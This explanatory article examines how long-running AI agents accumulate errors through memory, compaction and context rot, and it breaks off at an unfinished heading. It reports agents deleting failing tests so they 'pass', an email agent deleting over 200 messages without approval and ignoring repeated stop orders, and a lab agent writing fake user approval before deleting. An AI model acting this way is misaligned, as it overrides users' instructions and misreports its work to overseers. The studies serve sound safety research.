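# Slowly Accumulating Errors in Long-Running AI Agents with Persistent Memory

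## How agents work for weeks and where their errors are stored

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it calls software tools, reads the results and calls more tools, with little human input between steps. A long-running agent does this for days or weeks on one piece of work, such as building a program, monitoring a stream of data or keeping a company's records. The model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so over a long job the agent depends on summaries, notes and files that it wrote earlier. A mistake in one of these can shape its work long after the step that produced it. Errors of this sort build up slowly, in amounts small enough that nobody notices on the day, and they arise in ordinary use. (Attackers can also plant false entries in an agent's memory on purpose, which is a security problem with a literature of its own.)

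### One task, followed through the loop

Training sets the weights of an agent's model, the numbers that determine its output, and they stay fixed while the agent works. The model also retains nothing between queries, so continuity comes from the harness, the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and selects the text the model receives.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. Codex sends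 the whole history every time because OpenAI chose to keep each request independent of the last.

Suppose a company asks an agent to keep its register of suppliers for a month. On the first morning, the model requests the file of an invoice from a supplier called Hartmann. The harness opens the file and adds its text to the prompt, and the model changes Hartmann's payment term in the register to 60 days. The invoice offered 60 days for that order alone, and the usual term is 30, so the agent has recorded a one-time exception as the standard term.

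Every invoice, email and command output the agent reads goes into the prompt, so by the afternoon the prompt is close to the limit of the context window. This is the most text the model can handle in one query, including both input and output, and it is measured in tokens, or word fragments. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, enough to fill the window. Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code, its coding agent, treat the filling window as the main constraint on the user, partly because the model becomes less accurate before the window is full, an effect engineers call context rot.

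The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the conversation so far and replaces the older text with the summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary in Claude Code keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and drops redundant tool output, and the agent continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. According to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), the harness also reloads some material from disk after compaction, including the project's main instruction file and the agent's saved notes. A remark that the user made only in conversation stays in the agent's context only if the summary includes it.

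The agent also writes notes to files outside its context window. Text or data that is stored outside the window and brought back in later sessions is called persistent memory. In Anthropic's example, its model Claude played Pokémon and kept tallies over thousands of game steps, drew maps and recorded which attacks worked. After each context reset, it read its notes and resumed playing.

Each new session starts with an empty context window. *Using agent memory* explains that Anthropic's hosted agents lose whatever state they built up when a session ends, unless they saved it in a memory store, a collection of text files that later sessions can open as a folder. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a short script that carries work from one session to the next. The script picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from the task and the saved notes, calls the agent,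 runs tests, adds a line to a progress file, updates the list and starts again. AI Engineer (2026) outlines a more careful version from Anthropic's work. A first agent turns the request into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests, and every later session begins by reading the progress file. The engineers stored the feature list as structured data because their models overwrote that less often than ordinary prose.

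In the supplier case, the second day's agent reads "Hartmann, 60 days" in its notes and has no reason to open the invoice again.

### Where an error can outlive its step

By now the Hartmann mistake may be in up to four places, each with different people or checks that might catch it.

In the context window, the false term is still near the invoice it came from. The model may correct itself on a second reading, a command may fail and expose the problem, or a person following the session may object. The model's own checking is the weakest of these safeguards, since Osmani reports that models reliably grade their own work too favourably and answer "yes" too often when asked whether they have finished. An error that exists only in the context window disappears when the session ends, because the window empties.

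After compaction, the summary may still contain the 60 days when the invoice is no longer in the context window. *Agent memory*, a survey of memory designs from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, describes this danger of a mistaken conclusion surviving after the material behind it has gone. Omissions are even harder to catch. Anthropic warns that over-aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. Standing instructions can disappear the same way.

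The user is the natural person to notice a bad summary, but not every harness makes that easy. In slhck.info's *agent handoffs and human bottleneck* (2026), a programmer who had relied on compaction complains that when he returned to a session, he could not easily see what the summary had kept and discarded. Bolin explains that compaction in Codex now produces an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can decode, so the user cannot read it. An unedited log of everything that happened helps, though someone still needs a reason to check it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that stores this log apart from the context window, so that the harness can go back to any part of it, and notes that messages removed in compaction are recoverable only if they were stored.

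The memory store has longer-lasting effects because its contents come back session after session. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads two kinds of file at the start of every conversation: instructions that people write, and notes that the model writes for itself based on corrections and preferences. The harness supplies both as text for the model to consider and enforces neither. When two instructions conflict, the model may follow either one, so Anthropic advises people to review the files periodically and remove anything outdated or contradictory. AAIF adds that an entry can be wrong before it is stored. A user who picks Python for one prototype has not declared a lasting preference, just as Hartmann did not change its terms. Over time, such a file mixes current guidance, old decisions, debugging notes and guesses in the same plain text.

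To notice a wrong entry, a person would have to open the file and already know the truth. That is realistic for a short file. But Anthropic's hosted stores can hold 2,000 entries of about 25,000 tokens each, or some 50 million tokens in total, and nobody reads that much through. Automated upkeep can replace part of the reading, but it can also introduce mistakes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises memory. Customers choose whether a person approves the changes first.

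The last place errors are stored is in the documents, records and code that the agent maintains. Bolin remarks that a coding agent's main output is often the files it edits, not its closing message. Errors here reach people and programs that never dealt with the agent. Code is the most thoroughly checked, because compilers, tests and reviewers all examine it, but an agent may weaken those checks. Osmani recounts that Anthropic added a warning to its prompt against removing or editing tests, because agents commonly deleted failing tests to make them "pass". Errors in records take longer to catch. In the supplier case, Hartmann's accounts department would probably be the first to notice, when the money arrived a month late. The only check on a report or policy document may be a reader who remembers an earlier version. Osmani says that fully auditing even 24 hours of autonomous work is expensive.

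An error left in one of these copies can also spread back to the others. If a clerk corrects the register but not the agent's notes, the agent may see the mismatch in its next session and change the cell back to 60. If the clerk corrects only the notes, the agent may relearn the false term from the register. The clerk has to correct every copy but may know of only one.

### Three ways for errors to accumulate

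People often say an agent has "degraded" when it has done badly after a month. The word covers three different patterns, and the agent's error rate rises in only one of them.

Independent errors simply add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that the supplier agent writes 20 facts a day into its memory, that 2% of them are false and that nobody removes any. After 30 days the store holds 600 entries, and about 12 of them are false:

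20 × 0.02 × 30 = 12

The number of false entries would vary by chance, and most such months would end with between 5 and 19. But the false share of the store is 2% on every day of the month. A report that draws on 50 entries has about a 64% chance of including at least one false one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), on day 5 as well as day 30. There are more errors to clean up at the end of the month, but the agent is no less reliable than it was at the start.

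Compounding errors cause further errors. The agent reads the false Hartmann entry, notes that the company has cash to spare next month, and then writes a general rule that suppliers of this size accept 60 days. One misreading has become three false entries, and the agent reasoned sensibly from what was in front of it to reach the last two. To put numbers on this, let the agent go on writing its 20 facts a day at the same 2%, and let each false entry already in the store lead, on average, to one new false entry every 20 days. Each day's count is then the previous day's count times 1.05, plus 0.4 for that day's fresh mistakes. After 30 days:

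0.4 × (1.05³⁰ − 1) / 0.05 ≈ 27

If the agent uses its notes more, so that each false entry produces another every 10 days, the same sum with 0.10 in place of 0.05 gives 66.

| False entries standing after | No reuse | One new false entry per 20 days | One new false entry per 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 days | 8 | 13 | 23 |
| 30 days | 12 | 27 | 66 |

After ten days the three columns are almost identical, and anyone who tested the agent for a week would conclude that reuse hardly matters. By day 30 the false share of the store has risen from 2% to about 4% in the middle case and 10% in the heaviest. In the middle case, the agent adds about 1.6 false entries on day 30, up from an average of 0.4 on day 1. The model's weights and its 2% rate of fresh mistakes stay the same throughout. The agent gets worse because the text that the harness gives it to read has changed.

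These rates are made up, and the growth could not continue indefinitely, since a real agent rereads only part of its store. Growth also depends on correction. If a reviewer finds and deletes a tenth of the false entries each day, while each remaining entry leads to a new one every 20 days, the count reaches about 6 on day 30 and never passes 8. Whether errors keep accumulating therefore depends on whether people and checks remove them faster than the agent builds on them, which is why it matters so much who would notice them.

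Osmani describes two ways errors compound in practice. In memory drift, an agent picks up a shortcut from a few atypical cases and then applies it broadly. In the other, the harness summarises the original request and later summarises the summary, so the goal becomes less precise each time.

An agent can make a rare large error even if it has no memory. If the supplier agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of doing something drastic, such as overwriting the whole register with a half-finished copy, a test of 20 steps would show this about 2% of the time. At 200 steps a day, the chance that it has happened at least once is 18% after the first day, 63% after the fifth, and above 99% after a month. The risk at each step stays the same, and the overall chance rises only because the agent takes more steps. A company that sees the register vanish in the second week may wrongly conclude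 that the agent had been getting worse.

Giving the agent an empty memory and clean files on day 30, then letting it continue, can show whether its errors were compounding or independent. If they were compounding, its daily error rate falls back to the day-one level. If they were independent, the old false entries are gone, but the agent adds new ones at the same rate as before, and the chance that it takes the drastic step does not change.

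The remedies differ too. The remedy for independent errors is to make fewer mistakes per entry, and it makes little difference which day's entries a reviewer checks. When errors compound, early checks help far more than late ones because, in the middle case above, a false entry from day 1 has become about four by day 30, while one from day 29 has hardly had time to spread. Rare large errors call for limits on what any single step can do. For example, Claude Code lets users install a rule in the harness that blocks a given action whatever the model outputs, which a line in a memory file cannot do.

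## Weaker recall and rule-following as the context fills

An agent can make mistakes even when its notes are accurate and its summary is complete. As the context fills, the model may misread an invoice or fail to act on an instruction that is still in the window word for word, an effect called context rot. The effect ends with the session, but the agent may write a misreading into its notes, where it persists.

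### Finding one fact in a growing text

In the usual experiment, researchers hide one sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text (the "haystack") and ask the model a question that only this sentence answers. They can lengthen the haystack while keeping the question the same, so a drop in accuracy must come from the extra text.

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that early models did best when the needed information was at the start or end of the input and much worse when it was in the middle. According to a review of earlier work in *TimeStampEval* (2025), GPT-4's recall also fell once the input passed roughly 64,000 tokens. *Needle Threading* (2024) found that most models still could not make effective use of their full advertised context, though GPT-4o and Jamba-1.5 Large made no mistakes at any length. OpenAI has since reported perfect recall for GPT-4.1 wherever the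 target information appears in a million-token input.

These perfect scores overstate the models' recall, because in the classic test the question shares key words with the answer and the model only has to match them. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) made the test harder and ran it on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. It used essays or research papers as the haystack and varied the input length (eight values) and the needle's position (eleven). One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the needle was a sentence about writing every week. Each question had eight needles, some closer to its wording than others.

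Every model got worse as the text grew, and the decline was faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's. With short inputs, the better models found even these needles, so question difficulty cannot explain the decline. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 work.

Chroma then added "distractors", sentences on the same topic that do not answer the question, such as a tip from a college professor when the question asks for a classmate's. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A confident wrong answer is worse for an agent that keeps notes, because it goes into the notes as a fact, while a refusal leaves a gap. A month of supplier invoices is full of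 distractors, because every invoice has a payment term and most of them concern some other supplier or order.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past conversations. In one version the model received the whole history (about 113,000 tokens), and in the other only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the model families did better on the short version. Letting a model reason at length before it answered helped with both versions but did not close the gap. In one case Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it gave both.

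Chroma presents these declines as curves and gives no overall figure for their size. The company works on retrieval, the step that picks out relevant passages before a model reads them, so it benefits from the conclusion that long inputs are unreliable. However, it published its code for others to check.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) ran a similar test in *Not All Needles Are Found* and reported the scores. They inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, condensed to ten lengths, and asked four models about those facts. Some questions asked for a fact as written ("recall") and others for a conclusion that followed from it ("inference"). The table compares the average score over all lengths with the score when the text filled the model's context window.

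| Model (window in tokens) | Recall, all lengths | Recall, full window | Inference, all lengths | Inference, full window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (1,000,000) | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (128,000) | 99.4% | 99.0% | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5-mini (272,000) | 96.4% | 89.0% | 95.8% | 88.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (175,000) | 78.7% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 48.0% |

Two of the models performed steadily, one of them over a million tokens. GPT-5-mini's performance was stable until about 100,000 tokens and then dropped sharply. Its advertised context window is more than twice the size of DeepSeek's, but it was less reliable in the second half of that window than DeepSeek was across its entire window.

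To prevent invented answers, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili instructed GPT-5-mini to say when the answer was not in the text. It invented less, but its recall with a full window fell from 89% to 72% because it also answered that facts were missing when they were there. The same instruction hardly changed the recall of the other three models.

The two researchers also scattered ten facts through a full window in nine different patterns. They conclude that scattering itself hurts performance, apart from any weakness in the middle of the text. Their evidence is mixed. GPT-5-mini found all ten facts when most of them sat near the two ends and none when they clustered in the centre, which looks like that middle-of-the-text weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 supports their view better, since its inference score was 20% or lower even with the facts near the ends. The researchers ran only one ten-fact quiz per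 pattern for each instruction, which is too few to settle the matter.

### Million-token windows in 2026

By 2026 the leading companies all sold models with windows of about a million tokens and had moved to a harder test, MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). It fills the window with a long conversation in which the user makes similar requests several times, and the model must then return the answer to a particular one, such as the third. The hard version has eight of these similar requests, or "needles". An agent's history contains many near-identical files and commands, so MRCR resembles it much more closely than a test that hides one odd sentence in a novel.

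The scores below are for the second version of the test, MRCR v2. They come from a trade-press report, *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026); a blog post, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026); and a May 2026 article that SoylentNews reposted.

| Model | Score at about 1 million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | Buntz |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.3% | Buntz |
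| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | Buntz |
| GPT-5.4 (512,000 to 1 million tokens) | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | SoylentNews |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | SoylentNews |

The laboratories generally measure these scores themselves, and small discrepancies are common. For example, *Long Context Benchmarks* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5%. A score at a million tokens shows how much a model misses, but finding how much of that is due to length requires the same model's score on a shorter input. Google reported 77% for Gemini 3 Pro at 128,000 tokens, so the longer input lowered its score by about 51 points.

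The best models of spring 2026 missed about a quarter of the answers at a million tokens, and others missed two thirds or more. Newer models are not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6, a drop that CodingFleet, a software vendor, attributes to calibration. CodingFleet also gives second-hand figures for the easier test, in which GPT-5.5 found a single needle among a million tokens 96% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 89% of the time. With eight needles, their scores fell to 74% and 56%. If those figures hold, the strongest models have nearly solved finding one distinctive fact, but not picking the right fact out of several similar ones.

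Some companies are trying to change the mechanism itself. Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami, says its model scores 83 on the same test and can read 12 million tokens, because it compares each word with a selected part of the text instead of all of it. SoylentNews reports these as the company's own claims.

### Keeping to instructions over a long run

An instruction is text in the context window like any other, but the model has to apply it at every step without being prompted, perhaps hours after reading it. Researchers use the term "instruction drift" for a decline in how well an agent does this over a long run.

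The most detailed measurements come from Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. In each trial a model helped a software team investigate a failed connection, using tools that returned made-up data. At turn 2 it read a policy file with eight rules. Three were requirements, such as including the incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. A program could check all eight by matching text. The conversation went on with routine prompts until a chosen turn between 5 and 25, when the user requested a long report on the incident. Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models, and the rules stayed in the context throughout. (Compaction can also delete a rule outright, which *Governance Decay* (2026) measures.)

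The table shows the share of final reports that obeyed the ban on bullet points.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 43% | 60% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral and Qwen still included the incident number every time, so an operator who monitored the agent by checking for that number would have seen nothing wrong. The decline also came early, since even the longest trials reached only about 35,000 tokens, a small part of what these models can read.

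The data support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist, because most of the decline is in the ban on bullet points. Mistral also began to break the ban on code blocks, obeying it in 53% of reports by turn 25, but models mostly kept the bans on headings, on the first person and on the word "however" at 87% or better. Qwen met one of the requirements, to end each response with a fixed marker, in fewer than half of its reports at every depth. Bullet points suit a long incident report, so the ban on them may have failed because it conflicted most with the final request. Each figure in the table also rests on only 30 trials, so differences of about ten points are unreliable.

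For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only how often a report broke at least one rule, and the results varied widely. Without any added text, the share of reports that broke a rule rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 23% to 70% for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4.1 showed no trend. GPT-4o broke a rule in every report at turn 5, so its rate could not rise. A test at turn 25 alone would have shown high rates for both GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, although only Claude 3 Haiku had got worse.

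Nobody in Gamage's scenario argued against the rules. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in their *Technical Report* (2025), tested agents that faced such arguments. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with an assigned goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of its holdings low. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as a stakeholder's message about the pensions that higher profits would support. None of the news or emails contained an instruction to change the agent's goal.

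The researchers measured drift by comparing two runs of the same agent, one without pressure and one with it. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Agents told to cut emissions ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.37, and agents told to make profits ended between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

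That fix was not enough when the agent had to switch goals. In a second experiment, the prompt told the agent to make profits first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a target. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse most models were at returning. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never strayed from the assigned goal in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was a slight tendency to keep the old holdings, which was stronger in the other models. These models all date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer ones because it was already too easy for Sonnet.

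Long-running agents also tend to collect instructions, since users add rules to the instruction file as problems come up. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) varied the number of requirements but not the length of the run. Coding agents built the server side of a blogging application, always to the same specification and with the same 291 automatic checks on its behaviour. The simplest version of the task fixed only the web framework. Fuller versions also prescribed how to organise the code, which database to use and which library should connect the code to the database.

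The application worked less well as requirements were added. Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half the checks on the simplest task, and their pass rates fell by an average of 30 percentage points on the fullest. Qwen3-Coder-Next with a minimal harness fell from 86% to 46%, and MiniMax-M2.5 with a richer harness fell from 96% to 79%. MiniMax's pass rate did not fall when only one requirement was added. The decline was not always steady, because GPT-5.2 fell from 78% to 27% and then rose to 48% on the fullest task.

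Despite its title, *Constraint decay* cannot show that agents forget their rules, because the agent received every requirement at the outset and using a database library adds other ways to fail. Dente and colleagues traced about 45% of the logical failures to the code that handles data. A human programmer would also find the fullest version of the task harder. The result does show that an agent with a month's worth of added rules may do worse than it did on day one, even in a fresh session with nothing false in its files.

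### Competing explanations

One explanation for context rot is attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier text when it produces the next word. The weights add up to one, so any weight given to new text leaves less for the old. In Gamage's trials, the context at turn 5 averaged 2,639 tokens, or 12,623 with descriptions of 20 irrelevant tools added. If a model spread its attention evenly, a policy of 100 tokens would get 3.8% of it in the shorter context and 0.8% in the longer one. Real models give more weight to text that seems relevant, and some may do this far better than others, which would fit the steady results from Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gamage favours this explanation but could not examine the weights, because commercial models do not expose them.

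Chroma's recall experiments give some support to the idea that length itself weakens recall, since models lost accuracy when the team added nothing but irrelevant text. Length cannot be the whole explanation, however, because all 18 models did better when the team shuffled the haystack's sentences, which left the length and the words unchanged. Neither Chroma nor anyone else has explained why.

The evidence that length alone harms rule-following is even weaker. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift mostly disappeared, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell old holdings. A repeated token is easy to ignore, so this does not rule out an effect from ordinary text. Gamage ran a more realistic control, replacing the irrelevant cloud-computing tools with neutral monitoring tools whose descriptions were of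 similar length. The neutral tools caused none of the cloud tools' damage in Llama 3.3 70B and 38% of it in Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gamage ran this control only on those two models, where the damage was 7 and 13 percentage points to begin with. Across all the trials, the number of tokens predicted rule-breaking and the number of turns did not, which suggests that length does have an effect.

Similar-looking text explains many recall failures better than context length does. In Chroma's test, adding one distractor lowered accuracy while barely changing the haystack's length, and MRCR is hard because its needles resemble one another. Similarity doesn't explain instruction drift as well, because a server log contains little that resembles a ban on bullet points, so the model has no similar rule to confuse it with.

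Imitation may account for more of the drift. A model continues the text in front of it, and after 20 turns much of that text is its own earlier output. If the agent has traded for profit 30 times, the most natural continuation is another profitable trade, regardless of the instructions at the top of the prompt. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the agent's past replies with nonsense. The more nonsense replies the context contained, the more the agents failed to act on their instructions, and the models that drifted most in the original experiment tended to be affected most. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

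They also had two models continue each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet made some unsuitable purchases when it took over from GPT-4o mini, though it had made none in its own runs. Most of these differences were not significant either, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up, found a similar pattern. Several newer models took over the trading task after GPT-4o mini had run it for 30 steps. The standard models typically picked up some of its drift. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, generally identified the original goal and returned to it.

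Imitation could also explain why Gamage's requirements held. A response that opens with the required header gives the next response an example to follow. Avoiding bullet points sets no such visible example, but once a model uses one, later responses can copy it. Gamage objects that if this were right, models would have met the requirements reliably from the start, and some did not. This doesn't rule out imitation, because a model that leaves a marker out of its first few replies has its own omissions to copy. Giving a model 25 turns of flawless history and checking whether it still breaks the rule would separate the two explanations. Gamage describes this experiment but leaves it to future work.

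If attention is the problem, repeating the rule near the end of the context should help, and Gamage recommends doing so every seven to ten turns, depending on the model. The paper doesn't test this remedy. The interval comes from a "safe turn depth", which Gamage defines as the point where compliance drops to 50%, so a model at its safe depth already breaks the rule half the time. If imitation is the problem, repeating the rule may help less as the agent's own violations accumulate, and it would be better for the harness to remove them from the history. Drift would then compound within a single session, because each violation would make the next more likely.

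Starting a new session removes both the long text and the old replies, so it should help under either explanation. If an agent's mistakes stop when it restarts with the same notes and files, the crowded window was the cause. If they continue, the operator should check the notes, the files or the number of rules. Long jobs seldom allow a fresh start, though, because the usual remedy for a full window is compaction, in which the same model summarizes its context when that context is fullest.

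## The email agent that lost its instruction to ask first

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an AI agent access to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages without asking, and Yue concluded that compaction had removed her instruction.

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that Yue ran on a Mac mini and contacted from her phone. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The programmer Willison (2026) describes on his blog the screenshots she posted, which show the agent running one deletion command after another. One includes the comment "Keep looping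 until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but the commands continued. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

Willison quoted Yue's posts on 23 February, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives the same date. The deletions may have happened the evening before, because Willison posted at about 1 pm and Yue's screenshots show early-evening times.

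The only evidence for the compaction explanation is Yue's own report. The screenshots show a chat and the agent's commands, but not the summary that supposedly lacked her instruction. Yue had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which she wrote that she might have missed something and had not figured that part out. A lost instruction could have started the deletions, but it does not explain why the agent continued after three new orders to stop.

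### The same task in a laboratory

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built a test modelled on Yue's report. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), most of them from a public archive of the energy company Enron. They told an agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It had a tool for deleting emails, and the software let it use the tool without approval. Whenever the agent paused, a script replied "Keep going." or something similar, but never approved a deletion.

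When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it using OpenClaw's summarising prompt, then continued from the summary. The agent deleted nothing before this compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. In the researchers' example session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam email, and the agent then deleted ten messages.

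The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Losing the instruction made deletion more than four times as likely, although the agent still deleted nothing in most sessions without it.

The sample is effectively smaller than 100 sessions, because Wang and colleagues compacted 20 runs and continued each one five times with differently worded prompts. Only five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. The study also had no control in which the agent read the whole inbox without compaction. The inbox would not have fitted in the model's context window of about 140,000 tokens.

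The researchers then repeated the sessions from the same summaries, but restated the instruction in the user's first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, it wrote text resembling the user's approval and deleted an email based on that text. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same step, and it went on to delete eight emails.

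### How often summaries lose a rule

The inbox case involved one task and one rule, "wait for me." To find out how general the loss is, Wang and colleagues built a wider test called CONPACT. It covers side constraints, their term for instructions about how to do the work that stay in force until the user withdraws them. A side constraint can disappear without any change to the goal. The researchers wrote 15 side constraints, such as giving measurements in metric units, never opening the confidential folder, and showing each message to the user before sending it.

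The researchers inserted one rule at a time at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, then used each compaction method to shorten the history, typically to between 350 and 860 tokens. The histories were chats, tool-using sessions or long research tasks. The researchers tested each method on 750 combinations of history and rule. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each summary still contained the rule, and its judgments matched a human's on all 50 summaries the human checked.

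On average, 17% of the rules survived, but the rate varied widely by method. Keeping only the last five turns, or stripping out less informative words, preserved almost no rules. Four set-ups in which a freely downloadable model wrote the summary averaged about 9%. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on fewer but longer histories, kept about 50%. With OpenClaw's prompt, it kept 98% of the rules in research histories and 7% in chats.

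The chats are a harsh test because each one joins about 128 separate conversations, and a summary can easily leave out a rule about metric units from the first. But the methods also lost constraints when no conversations had been joined. When the researchers took 126 constraints that people had written into real requests for software fixes, along with the agent's real work on those requests, no method kept more than 29% of the constraints.

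Rules that came later in the history were more likely to survive compaction. In the tool-using sessions, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of the rules at the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those just before compaction. A user who sets out the rules and then lets the agent work, as Yue did, puts them where they were least likely to be kept. Retention in the tool-using sessions also fell as the history grew, from about 90% at 10,000 tokens, while the summary stayed roughly the same length.

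In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found far less loss in ordinary use. They took 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent until the harness compacted the history. A language model extracted 269 constraints the users had stated, and another pass checked each against the next summary. About 81% survived. A second judge, from a different company, put survival at about 75%.

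The summaries lost some kinds of constraint far more often than others. They dropped 6% of the feature requirements, such as what a screen should display, but 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch.

This also narrows the gap between 81% and 17%. CONPACT by definition excludes descriptions of the product, so the closer comparison is with the roughly 64% of working rules and limits that survived in the real sessions. The rest of the gap probably has several causes. The real rules concerned the current work, while most of CONPACT's were unrelated to the surrounding history, and different models wrote the summaries.

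### Why the product survives and the rule does not

A badly written prompt cannot be the whole cause. OpenClaw's prompt reserves a section of the summary for constraints and preferences. Salle and colleagues used a prompt that asked for constraints that should persist, and the summaries still left them out. They suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. An agent can continue without knowing what it must not do. Most features also survive because a list of finished work mentions them in passing, even if the model makes no effort to preserve them.

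Lost facts are also easier to recover than lost instructions. Suppose the clerk in the supplier example had told the agent in conversation never to change a payment term without asking. If the summary omits a supplier's address, the agent can reread it in the register, but the register doesn't contain the clerk's rule. The agent's own files describe the product, so it can recover most of what it has lost about the product by reading them, while a rule that the user only typed into the chat is not stored anywhere else.

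This can hide the damage from anyone who looks only at results. Salle and colleagues ran agents on long programming and research tasks and varied how often compaction occurred. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with early compaction on one benchmark, which asks agents to reproduce published research. It scored about 0.60 when compaction came at 260,000 tokens or later and 0.38 when it came at 160,000.

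In one of these benchmarks, the agent had to rebuild a program that it could run but whose source code it could not see. The prompt gave three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

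Each summary builds on the last one, and nothing restores a rule that an earlier summary left out, so losses accumulate. If each summary had a 36% chance of losing a working rule, as in the real sessions, a rule would have about a 26% chance of surviving three compactions (0.64³). The actual chance could be higher, since a rule that has reached one short summary may be easier to copy into the next. The rise from one lost rule to 2.65 also overstates the accumulation, because Opus 4.6 compacted far less often than the other two models, so later summaries came mostly from the models that lost the most from the start.

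### What agents do without the rule

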